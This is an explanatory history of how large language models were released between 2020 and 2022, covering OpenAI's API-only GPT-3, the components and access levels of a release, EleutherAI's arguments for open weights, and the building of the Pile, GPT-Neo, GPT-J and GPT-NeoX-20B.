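# Open replications and gated research releases of large language models, 2020–2022

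## What did OpenAI withhold in 2020, and what can a developer choose to release?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. In 2020 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, built one called GPT-3, about ten times the size of any earlier model of its type, and offered it as a paid online service without releasing the model itself. Between March 2021 and August 2022 five other groups built similar models, some much smaller and some just as large, and gave away some or all of what they had made. They were EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers; BigScience, an international research workshop; Meta, the owner of Facebook; the Russian internet company Yandex; and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Whether they were right to do so depends a good deal on what they released and to whom.

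### How a language model works, and what GPT-3 showed

A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. In training, the program processes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that the program multiplies and adds to calculate the probabilities, so that the right token would have scored a little higher. After a very large number of these adjustments, the parameters, also called weights, hold everything the model has learned. They can be stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run, study and alter the model. Everyone else has to ask the owner or build another model.

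In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of that text came from a quality-filtered version of Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web. The rest came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. OpenAI drew more often on the sources it trusted, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered web text.

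The paper became famous for its way of using the model. Earlier systems usually needed fine-tuning for each task, meaning further training on thousands of labelled examples, which changes the parameters. Brown and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, the text a user types in. For translation, they would give GPT-3 some English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence, and have it continue the text. They called this few-shot learning when the prompt contained several worked examples (typically 10 to 100) and zero-shot when it contained only an instruction.

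On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several. Both scores were higher than those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did worse on other tests. On Natural Questions, which leans towards detailed facts from Wikipedia, it got 29.9%, compared with 36.6% for a much smaller fine-tuned model.

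Few-shot learning also depended on model size. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that worked examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered that of their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, by almost 20. Researchers therefore could not study how few-shot learning works on just any small model. But a version with 2.7 billion parameters, the size at which EleutherAI would later begin, already beat the previous LAMBADA record when given examples, so they did not need the full 175 billion either.

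Size costs money, and the usual measure of the cost is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training. Brown and colleagues count six operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the program does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, which makes two. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to six. For GPT-3:

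6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own figure is 3.14 × 10^23 operations, because it uses the precise parameter count of 174.6 billion. Both figures leave out the compute for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, which usually adds less than a tenth. A machine doing a million billion operations every second would need about ten years to train GPT-3. The formula also shows why models shouldn't be compared by parameters alone, since a model of GPT-3's size trained on half as much text uses half the compute. From here on, a "GPT-3-scale" model is one trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, or more.

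### Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights

OpenAI had withheld a model before. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared deceptive and abusive text at scale, so it published only a much smaller version, without the training code or the data. It then released larger versions in steps, which it called staged release, and published the full model in November 2019, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI said that by the summer of 2019 its staff had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

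OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers instead of releasing them in stages. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that hardly anyone except bigger companies could run them, so a hosted service would reach more people. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse. The company wrote that widening access over time "feels inherently safer" than publishing a model "where access cannot be adjusted".

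Of these reasons, only revenue and misuse support withholding the weights. A rival that had the weights could sell the same service, and a company can close the account of a customer who misuses a model but cannot take back weights it has released. The size of the models is a reason to offer a service, but OpenAI could have done that and published the weights as well.

It is less clear how pressing the danger was in 2020. Brown and colleagues had been watching forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They found little experimenting with language models since the spring of 2019 and no successful deployments. They judged that low- and mid-skilled actors posed no immediate threat, but that more reliable models could change this. They also found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, and called that a concerning milestone.

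Better evidence for releasing models through an API came later. In a comment to a US government agency on open weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them. This is a reasonably good example of how an API helps a developer catch misuse, though it involves later models and comes from the company that sells the access.

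OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 fairly strictly in 2020. The API opened as a private beta, and customers needed OpenAI's approval before putting an application into use. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it, and what the customer would do about misuse. A separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020 but, in OpenAI's words, "a very limited number of researchers". It gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

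Microsoft got much closer to GPT-3 than other outsiders, who had only the paper and, if OpenAI approved them, the API. On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products. The word "exclusively" caused some confusion because OpenAI went on offering the model to others, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted. OpenAI (2020) said that the deal had "no impact" on API customers. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that exclusivity meant unique access to GPT-3's underlying code, according to a copy of the report on the site techyes. Microsoft had also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained the model.

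### The parts of a release

A developer can release some parts of a model and withhold others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the material by purpose into the model itself, things that help outsiders judge its risks, and things that help them rebuild it. For a language model, there are about six items: the paper, the code, the training data, the final weights, copies of the weights from earlier in training, and the training logs.

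A paper describes how a model was built. Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's number of layers (96), its learning rate, its batch size and the proportions of its training text, and a group with enough money could try to reproduce the model from them. But a reader cannot test any of a paper's claims about the model from the paper alone. Training code saves a group rebuilding the model much of the engineering, but it contains nothing that the model learned, and it may not run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that code that depends on one organisation's private software libraries is largely useless to anyone else.

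Outsiders can use the training data to check whether a model had already seen the questions it was tested on. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore scored the model again on only the questions that showed no overlap with the training text. Its score fell from 86.4% to 86.0% on LAMBADA and from 82.3% to 79.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. Readers had to take these figures on trust because they did not have the text. Training data also helps researchers trace a bias or a memorised passage to its source. Developers have reasons to withhold it, including privacy, consent and intellectual property.

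A researcher with the final weights can run the model as often as their hardware allows, fine-tune it, and do interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computation produces its output. They can also keep the same copy for years so that a colleague can repeat the experiment. To find out which text the model learned a given fact or habit from, they need the training data as well.

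Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training. Researchers can compare a series of them to find out when a skill or a bias appeared, which they can't learn from the finished model. A developer can divide even this part of a release into several options. According to a copy of the GPT-J project's notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI offered three: a 9-gigabyte download for people who only wanted to run the model, a 61-gigabyte download that also included the values needed to continue training, and a set of partly trained checkpoints.

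Logs are the record of the training run. Some are generated automatically, such as the model's prediction error over time. Others are entries in a logbook, where the team writes down each day's failures, restarts and changes. Logs are most useful to other groups trying to build a model, since papers tend to describe the run that worked. They don't include the model, so outsiders can't run or examine it with the logs alone.

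### Who gets access, and how

Solaiman describes six levels of access, from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted website, API, downloadable and fully open. Nearly all releases of large language models in these years took one of three forms: API access, gated release or open release.

Researchers can use an API to query a model and measure its answers, for instance to test for bias or score it on a benchmark. They can sometimes infer details that the owner hasn't disclosed. Solaiman recounts that EleutherAI used its testing software to work out the sizes of the models behind OpenAI's API. Solaiman also describes the original GPT-3 API as allowing queries only, but OpenAI's launch post offered customers a way to train the model on their own examples. API users still can't inspect the model's weights or internal workings, or control which version they are using. OpenAI told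 its customers that it was constantly upgrading the technology, which is useful in a product but makes experiments harder to repeat. EleutherAI (2022) hoped that making models of this size available would aid research on using AI safely.

In a gated release, the developer sends the weights only to applicants it approves. Those applicants can do the same technical work as with an open model, within the terms they accept, but others cannot check their results unless they are approved too. The weights can also leak. Solaiman warns that researchers share things with their friends, and that a developer cannot see whether somebody has passed on a file. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked in 2022, 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service. Solaiman still thinks gating is worthwhile because it creates some barrier to access.

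A release is open if anyone can download the weights, even if the licence restricts how they are used and the developer withholds other components. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open models, which come with their code, data and documentation, from those where the public can download only some components. Solaiman counts GPT-J and BigScience's BLOOM as fully open. Whether a model is fully or partly open, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it or cut off their access, and users can remove any safety filter that comes with it.

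A free download is also of little use without a machine that can run it. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, and the graphics cards to hold them cost more than $300,000. By the same arithmetic, a model of GPT-3's size needs 350 gigabytes just to hold its weights, or at least five cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while GPT-J fits on one. OpenAI was therefore right that few people could run its models, and the same was true of the largest models that other groups gave away.

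Solaiman found that between 2018 and 2022, most language models with fewer than six billion parameters were released towards the open end of the range, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, stayed closed. The main exceptions came in 2022, four of them within four months.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | Open |
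| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Open |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Open |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Gated |
| June 2022 | YaLM-100B | Yandex | 100 billion | Open |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Open |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | Download after an online request form |

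## Why did EleutherAI think that releasing models would make AI safer?

EleutherAI, which made the first three of these releases, began as a joke. In the summer of 2020, Connor Leahy suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to build something like GPT-3, and another member replied "this but unironically", as EleutherAI (2021) recalled in a retrospective. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up their own server on Discord, a chat platform. They called it LibreAI but soon renamed it EleutherAI, after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

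Anyone could join EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a group with no formal membership, in which people started whatever projects interested them and held almost all their discussions in public. Most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid, and some lost interest before finishing their projects. Google first provided computing power through a programme that lends its chips to researchers, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided it later. When EleutherAI announced the CoreWeave deal in January 2021, it told members that in return for the hardware it would publish the weights, which it had planned to do anyway.

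In its retrospective, EleutherAI calls safety research "always a primary motivation". Leahy gave a looser account in a 2022 interview with the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software. He described the group as bored hackers, stuck at home in a pandemic and sad that they couldn't use GPT-3. He said they began to ask whether the project was a good idea once it went better than they had expected. EleutherAI published its full argument for release some months after it had promised the weights to CoreWeave.

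### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

Leahy had been in a dispute about release before. In 2019, as a student, he used free Google hardware to build a copy of the full-size GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. He announced the copy on 6 June, and on 13 June he abandoned his plan to publish it (Leahy, 2019).

*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 forum post named after Leahy's second announcement, describes how he changed his mind in between. Leahy had written an 11,000-word defence of releasing the weights on 1 July and asked readers to change his mind. Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour, which he found helpful but not convincing. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, persuaded him. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. But he now expected somebody to build a truly dangerous model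 one day, and he thought that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. He wrote that ridiculing people for delaying a release would lead to a race to the bottom.

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 performed much worse than the original. His *Addendum* (2019) reports that its prediction error was 109.5 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2, and 43.8 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.7. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, so the gap came from details of the training setup, which he thought would be easy to fix. He also worried that someone could save computing time by starting from his weights, which gave him another reason not to release them.

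In August 2019 OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and took this as a sign that coordination between developers was difficult but possible. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues then announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the full model at Brown University and put the weights online, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Leahy's restraint had therefore delayed a public copy by a few months at most.

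### The case for giving researchers the weights

In mid-2021 EleutherAI explained its reasoning in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The group took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a much larger version of existing language models, with no radically new ideas. If so, researchers could learn about dangerous future systems by studying current ones while these were still fairly harmless. They would need the weights for interpretability work, and they would need large models because some abilities, such as few-shot learning, become noticeable only at scale.

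The point about interpretability is correct, and EleutherAI could soon cite results as well. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the group's largest model, lists seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. The list supports EleutherAI's own releases a little less than it appears to, because one work dates from 2020, before the group had released any model, and another is about datasets of images and text. But researchers later did a good deal of interpretability work on EleutherAI's models.

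None of this shows that everyone needs the weights, since a developer could send them only to safety researchers. EleutherAI wanted to reach people with few resources, and it didn't trust companies to choose who got access because, it wrote in its retrospective, they have incentives to play down risks and discourage probing. That worry is fair, but EleutherAI was a volunteer group and could have vetted applicants itself. The argument for a fully open release therefore depends on its other claims that the models were not very dangerous and that keeping them from bad actors was futile.

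EleutherAI reasoned that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so models of this scale were not "world-endingly dangerous". A year without disaster from GPT-3 was weak evidence about misuse of the weights, because OpenAI had never released them. But the prediction that such models would not cause a catastrophe has held up well. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists a long series of open-weight models from 2023 onwards, many of them much more capable than GPT-3, and none has caused a disaster of that kind.

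EleutherAI also said that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might do. Leahy made the same point in his interview and said that the group had never wanted to publish everything. But a quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI named no size, ability or test between the two that would have led it to withhold a model. The limit therefore gave little guidance on any model that a developer was likely to build soon.

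### Was it already too late to withhold the models?

EleutherAI's best-known claim is that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published". The paper had shown that building such a model was straightforward and that adding computing power improved results. Leahy compared GPT-3 to the atomic bomb, whose only secret was that it was possible. Anyone with enough money could now build a similar model, and EleutherAI cited an OpenAI estimate that OpenAI was at best about six months ahead of replications. EleutherAI also listed six large models from other organisations.

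EleutherAI offered no calculation behind the 99%, which is best read as "nearly all". The six models show that big organisations could build such systems. One of them, Megatron-LM, dates from 2019, so companies were already scaling up before GPT-3. This makes OpenAI's paper look less decisive, but it also makes it less plausible that withholding one company's weights would have stopped the others.

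EleutherAI went further and argued that if "a bunch of random volunteers" could put together such a model in their free time, just about anyone could. At the time, those volunteers had released nothing larger than 6 billion parameters, and they never went beyond 20 billion. They also used donated hardware that most people could not get. Leahy's failed copy of GPT-2 is also evidence against the claim, since he had a published paper to work from and enough chips, but his model was still much worse. In his 2022 interview, he said that only a few dozen people, all inside large corporations, had really known how to train large models two years earlier, and that the number had perhaps grown to a few hundred.

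Many people could use a model like GPT-3 but couldn't make one. EleutherAI thought that they added little to the danger, because it expected the worst 1% of dangerous actors to cause more than 99% of the damage and assumed that these few could pay for their own models. Leahy gave the example of Russian disinformation, arguing that if a few hackers could build these models, the Russian government could buy a supercomputer and do the same.

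He was probably right about what a government could do if it chose to. But capable groups often use whatever is easily available. The state-linked hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft later caught used OpenAI's own service, even though their sponsors could presumably have afforded something else. Spammers and small propaganda outfits have more to gain from free weights, because they can't realistically train a model themselves. EleutherAI gave no evidence that these smaller groups would cause as little as 1% of the harm.

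Leahy's explanation of why release helps research strengthens this objection. He called it an "arbitrage opportunity". Training a large model is extremely expensive, but using one costs orders of magnitude less, so a group that pays for training once can equip many poorer researchers, and poorer criminals too. Leahy accepted this in the interview. He said people might use the models for spam, or for something bad he hadn't thought of, but he judged that the benefit to research was greater. That position is more defensible than claiming it is futile to withhold anything, and it leaves more room for others to weigh the benefits and harms differently.

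### Secrecy, and who does the most harm

EleutherAI also dismissed withholding models as "security through obscurity", the engineers' term for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Engineers distrust the practice because an attacker who discovers the design can get in, whereas publishing the design lets other people find and fix its flaws. The comparison doesn't fit GPT-3 very well, because OpenAI had published most of the design but kept control over access to the model. Engineers also can't patch readers' tendency to believe what they read, which is the weakness a propagandist exploits.

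Still, EleutherAI was right that withholding language models would not fix disinformation. Troll farms were cheap, and social media algorithms were already spreading their work. The group called language models "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had responded to Photoshop by banning it or restricting the study of image manipulation. It wanted researchers to study the attacks and develop countermeasures. Similarly, one of OpenAI's aims when it finally published the full GPT-2 had been to help people detect the model's output.

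Black and colleagues added in 2022 that governments and companies that can afford to train a large model are "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm with one than a random individual is. They found it curious that the people who called these models too dangerous to release proposed keeping them from others but did not propose to stop using them themselves.

The charge of inconsistency has some merit, although a company might sincerely believe that it can supervise its own use of a model better than it can supervise strangers. The comparison between a government and a random individual is less useful, because publishing the weights adds many other users while governments and companies keep their access. The combined harm from all these users is what matters, and it may come mostly from a few unusual people among them. Black and colleagues also need the claim that outsiders with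 the weights will discover and expose wrongdoing by powerful organisations. That is an argument for research access, where EleutherAI's case is stronger.

### Did open models speed up AI development?

People who worried about advanced AI also objected that open models would help everyone build more powerful systems sooner. Hobbhahn and Räuker discussed this problem in a post on the forum LessWrong. An EleutherAI member replied that the group's models were so far behind the best ones that they added very little, while safety research might well need them. The response was that if access can help researchers who care about safety, it can also help researchers who don't.

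This objection is more pressing because so little AI research is about safety. Hobbhahn and Räuker found 533 papers from 2021 on AI safety and at least 35,000 on AI in general. They admitted that their method was crude, but if the ratio is even roughly right, a model that anyone can download will reach far more people working on ordinary AI than on safety. It would have to be much more useful to the safety researchers to make up for this.

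Black and colleagues argued that releasing a 20-billion-parameter model would make AI safer. By their count, it was only the 13th largest of its kind, and the laboratories pushing hardest for new capabilities would gain little from it because they already had better models. The people who would benefit most had less money and equipment. The most valuable knowledge, that scaling worked at all, was already public.

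This answer works well for the leading laboratories' use of the weights, but less well for the other things EleutherAI gave away. Black and colleagues mention in a footnote that the developers of Jurassic-1, a larger commercial model, had trained it on the Pile, the text collection that EleutherAI built for its own models and published. So at least one of the group's releases helped a company build a larger model than EleutherAI ever did. Nvidia and Microsoft were also publishing training software at the time, which Leahy credited with making large models easier to build, and it is hard to say how much EleutherAI added to that.

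Black and colleagues conceded that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and those circumstances have changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so a developer that releases weights today can't easily say, as EleutherAI could, that its model is too far behind to matter.

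EleutherAI said less about precedent. In 2019 Leahy had held back a model he thought fairly safe, because he wanted to help establish a habit of caution. The 2021 post explains why a model like GPT-3 was safe enough to release, but not why the earlier reasoning no longer applied. Black and colleagues did urge other developers to think carefully about what they release, and how and when they release it. This is sensible advice, but a developer cannot take back weights if its judgement is wrong.

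### Leahy and Biderman since 2022

Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, an AI safety company they had founded. Under its policy of non-disclosure by default, Conjecture would publish models and research findings only if it decided to in a particular case. It wanted to consider the long-term effects before publication instead of limiting the damage afterwards. Leahy did not disown EleutherAI's releases. He still held that the danger came from people knowing that large models were possible, and on that view it makes sense to guard new ideas more closely than the weights of an outdated model. But in his 2022 interview he also said that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea", and that he expected human-level AI quite soon.

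In early 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, run by Stella Biderman and two colleagues, with Leahy on its board. Other groups now released large models, so EleutherAI no longer had to train them just to give researchers access, and it planned to spend more time studying them.

Biderman defended openness in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer held for the US Senate in 2023. The earlier argument had been that secrecy was futile. Biderman now argued that closed models were not safe and that "their dangers are just hidden". Biderman wrote that companies' safety filters were better at making models look safe than at making them safe, and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits. With EleutherAI's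 models, anyone could search the training data to see whether the model had copied a passage or made it up, or whether the data included their own writing. Biderman asked for more public computing power and for clearer copyright law, because organisations that wanted to publish their data were afraid of the legal risk.

These are good reasons to distrust a company's assurances about a closed model, but they don't show that an open one is safer, since anyone who has the weights can remove the filters. Biderman also told the senators that nobody knew how to detect AI-generated text reliably, so one obvious countermeasure to misuse was still missing two years after EleutherAI had called for countermeasures. Much of the case for releasing models also depends on having the training data as well as the weights. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined in 2026 came with the information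 about its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

By 2026 the two positions were further apart. Leahy had stepped down as head of Conjecture and become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. EleutherAI still holds that a handful of companies should not decide the future of the technology, an argument about power as much as safety. Its researchers have also begun to address the weakness that critics pointed out, by developing safeguards for open-weight models that are meant to survive fine-tuning by users who download the weights.

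## How did volunteers build GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B?

When EleutherAI began in 2020, it had free computing time but no training text. Connor Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, from his attempt to copy GPT-2. OpenAI had only outlined what was in GPT-3's training text and had not released it, so the volunteers had to collect their own.

### The Pile

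Common Crawl, a scrape of the web, supplied most of GPT-3's text. EleutherAI recalled its "abject horror" at what the average page looked like, and decided to rely on the scrape much less. On 1 January 2021, after months of work, the group published the Pile. Leo Gao and colleagues describe it in *The Pile* (2021) as 825 gibibytes of English-language text from 22 sources (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte).

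Common Crawl makes up only 18% of the Pile. The rest includes scientific papers, US court opinions, patents, computer code from GitHub, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, film subtitles, chat logs and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. It also includes several collections of books, one of which, from the file-sharing site Bibliotik, later led to copyright disputes. Like OpenAI, the group repeated the sources it valued most, so one full pass through the Pile covers 1,254 gibibytes. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao later documented the sources in *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022).

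To test the collection, Gao and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile, on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a cleaned-up web dataset. *The Pile* reports that the model trained on the Pile was better at predicting text from every part of it, which is not very surprising, since its training text came from the same sources. More usefully, the paper found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 did poorly on some of these sources, such as academic writing, so the Pile contained kinds of text that OpenAI's models had not learned well.

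### GPT-Neo

The volunteers wrote their first training code in Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for splitting a model across many chips. They hated it, but they managed to train two models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They considered these practice for something much larger and left them on their hard drives for months. They released the models as GPT-Neo on 21 March 2021, and the response surprised them. By July, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

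GPT-Neo was not a very good copy of GPT-3, even for its size. *GPT-J 6B*, EleutherAI's model card for its next model, compares the larger GPT-Neo with a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had described but not released. GPT-Neo scored 62.2% on LAMBADA, the last-word test, and OpenAI's model scored 67.1%. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the scores were 56.5% and 62.3%. EleutherAI had used about 40% more training compute than OpenAI. The two organisations worded their tests differently, which could explain some of the gap. But EleutherAI also tested Babbage, a model in OpenAI's API that it believed had only 1.3 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo did no better overall.

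### GPT-J

The group's next model, GPT-J, came much closer to GPT-3. While the group waited for hardware to train a larger model, it used its spare TPUs to train this one, which had 6 billion parameters. Ben Wang wrote new training code in JAX, a Google library that the volunteers found far easier to use. Aran Komatsuzaki, who proposed the project, wrote that it had taken far fewer person-hours than other large models, and credited the software and the chips. Training took about five weeks (InfoQ, 2021) and covered 402 billion tokens, which comes to about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 5% of the compute for the full GPT-3.

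EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021. It scored 69.7% on LAMBADA and 65.3% on Winogrande, while OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 70.3% and 64.5%. GPT-J was slightly behind on two other tests. Neither organisation had removed all the test questions from its training text, so both sets of scores may be a little too high. GPT-J is the closest EleutherAI came to a successful replication, but it matched one of the smaller GPT-3 models. The full-size model, which had made GPT-3 famous, scored 76.2% on LAMBADA and 70.2% on Winogrande.

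Google supplied the TPUs through its TPU Research Cloud, along with early access to a new way of running programs on them. In return, EleutherAI thanked Google in the model card and mentioned no other conditions. Jack Clark (2021), a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, wondered in *Import AI 253* who at Google was providing the compute and what they thought of the project.

### How the design differs from GPT-3's

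GPT-J and its successor, GPT-NeoX-20B, have nearly the same design, which Black and colleagues describe by comparing it with GPT-3's. All three models turn each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each vector separately.

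In the attention step, the model calculates a score for each pair of tokens that sets how much one influences the other. It multiplies one token's vector by a learned table of numbers to get a "query" and the other's by a second table to get a "key", then multiplies the query by the key. This calculation alone ignores word order, so OpenAI had GPT-3 learn an extra vector for each position in the text and add it to the vector of the token at that position.

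EleutherAI used rotary position embeddings instead, a method that Jianlin Su and colleagues had published in 2021. The program treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, so that each pair is a point on a flat surface, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If it rotates two vectors by the same angle, their product doesn't change. Only the difference between the two rotations matters, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they appear in the text:

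score(m, n) = (W_q x_m)ᵀ R(n − m) (W_k x_n) / √d

Here x_m and x_n are the vectors of the tokens at positions m and n, W_q and W_k are the learned tables, and d is the length of the query and key. R(n − m) rotates pair number i by the angle (n − m)θ_i, where θ_i = 10000^(−2i/d) and i starts at 0. The first pair turns one radian (about 57 degrees) per token of distance. Each later pair turns more slowly than the one before it, which helps the model distinguish long distances as well as short ones.

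EleutherAI rotated only a quarter of the numbers in each query and key, because its early experiments suggested that this gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. In GPT-J, that is 64 of 256 numbers. With d = 64 in the formula for the angles, the slowest pair turns by only about 16 degrees over the 2,048 tokens the model can process at once.

The other main change made training faster. In GPT-3, the feed-forward step has to wait for the attention step to finish:

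y = x + Attention(LN(x)), then output = y + FeedForward(LN(y))

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to keep them within a steady range. Wang had both steps start from the same input and added their results:

output = x + Attention(LN(x)) + FeedForward(LN(x))

Running the attention and feed-forward steps side by side saves time because a large model is spread over several chips. Each chip calculates part of a step's result, and the chips then have to exchange their parts and add them up. With this change, they do so only once per layer on the way through the model instead of twice. In Wang's code, this let the chips process 15% more text in the same time, but the feed-forward step can't use the attention step's result until the next layer. That did not noticeably hurt the model's predictions, although Wang compared only the early part of training.

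When the group wrote the code for GPT-NeoX-20B, it made a mistake in this part. It had meant to use one layer normalisation for both steps, as in GPT-J, but the code gave each step its own:

output = x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

The team noticed the error only after training had gone too far to restart. Black and colleagues reported it, although it added only about half a million parameters to the 20 billion and made no difference to performance in later experiments with small models.

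They also built a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-J used the one from GPT-2, which needs many tokens for computer code because programmers indent their lines with long runs of spaces. The new tokenizer represents any run of up to 24 spaces as a single token. In Black and colleagues' example, a short program that took 55 tokens with the old tokenizer takes 39 with the new one. The new tokenizer used about 10% fewer tokens on a sample of the whole Pile, but no fewer on a separate collection of ordinary web pages.

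The group built the new tokenizer from the Pile, so its vocabulary is more scientific than the previous tokenizer's, though both have the same number of tokens. "Hematopoietic" takes one token instead of six, and "Schwarzenegger" takes five instead of one.

### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI had wanted to build a model with far more than 20 billion parameters. In January 2021, Stella Biderman told members that CoreWeave would lend them, for free, enough graphics processors (GPUs) to train a model as large as GPT-3. Besides publishing the weights, EleutherAI promised to thank CoreWeave "very loudly" and to make a smaller model that imitated the large one and was cheaper to run. Biderman said that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and breaking Microsoft's monopoly.

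CoreWeave, which supplied the hardware, also got a week's head start in selling access to GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI announced the finished model a week before anyone could download it and described the delay as a thank-you to its donors. During that week, people could try the model on GooseAI, a new service run by CoreWeave and the company Anlatan.

By mid-2021 the volunteers had code that could handle 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide GPU shortage had delayed the hardware. They eventually trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, eight in each of twelve servers. The model and the extra values needed for training do not fit on one A100, so they spread each copy over a whole server, dividing the layers into four groups and splitting every layer between two GPUs. The twelve servers processed different text and combined their corrections to the weights.

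The main run took 1,830 hours, or about 76 days. At the same speed, training GPT-3 on this equipment would have taken about 14 months, which helps explain why the group settled for a smaller model. Tests and trial runs took the equivalent of another 920 hours.

In its second retrospective, EleutherAI recalled that the volunteers needed two weeks to get the cluster working properly. They wanted to keep checkpoints from the whole run but had forgotten to provide enough storage, so somebody had to move files elsewhere by hand. The run crashed more than once because nobody had moved them.

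The volunteers had planned to train GPT-NeoX-20B for one pass through the Pile, as was usual then. But the model was still improving, so they began a second pass and stopped in late January 2022. EleutherAI later saw this as an early sign that developers had been training large models on too little text, which DeepMind researchers reported a few months after the training ended.

### How much compute did it take?

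EleutherAI's published figures for this run don't quite agree. The retrospective puts the training text at 400 billion tokens. Black and colleagues give 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, both in their first draft and in the version they published in May 2022:

150,000 × 3.15 million ≈ 472 billion tokens

6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

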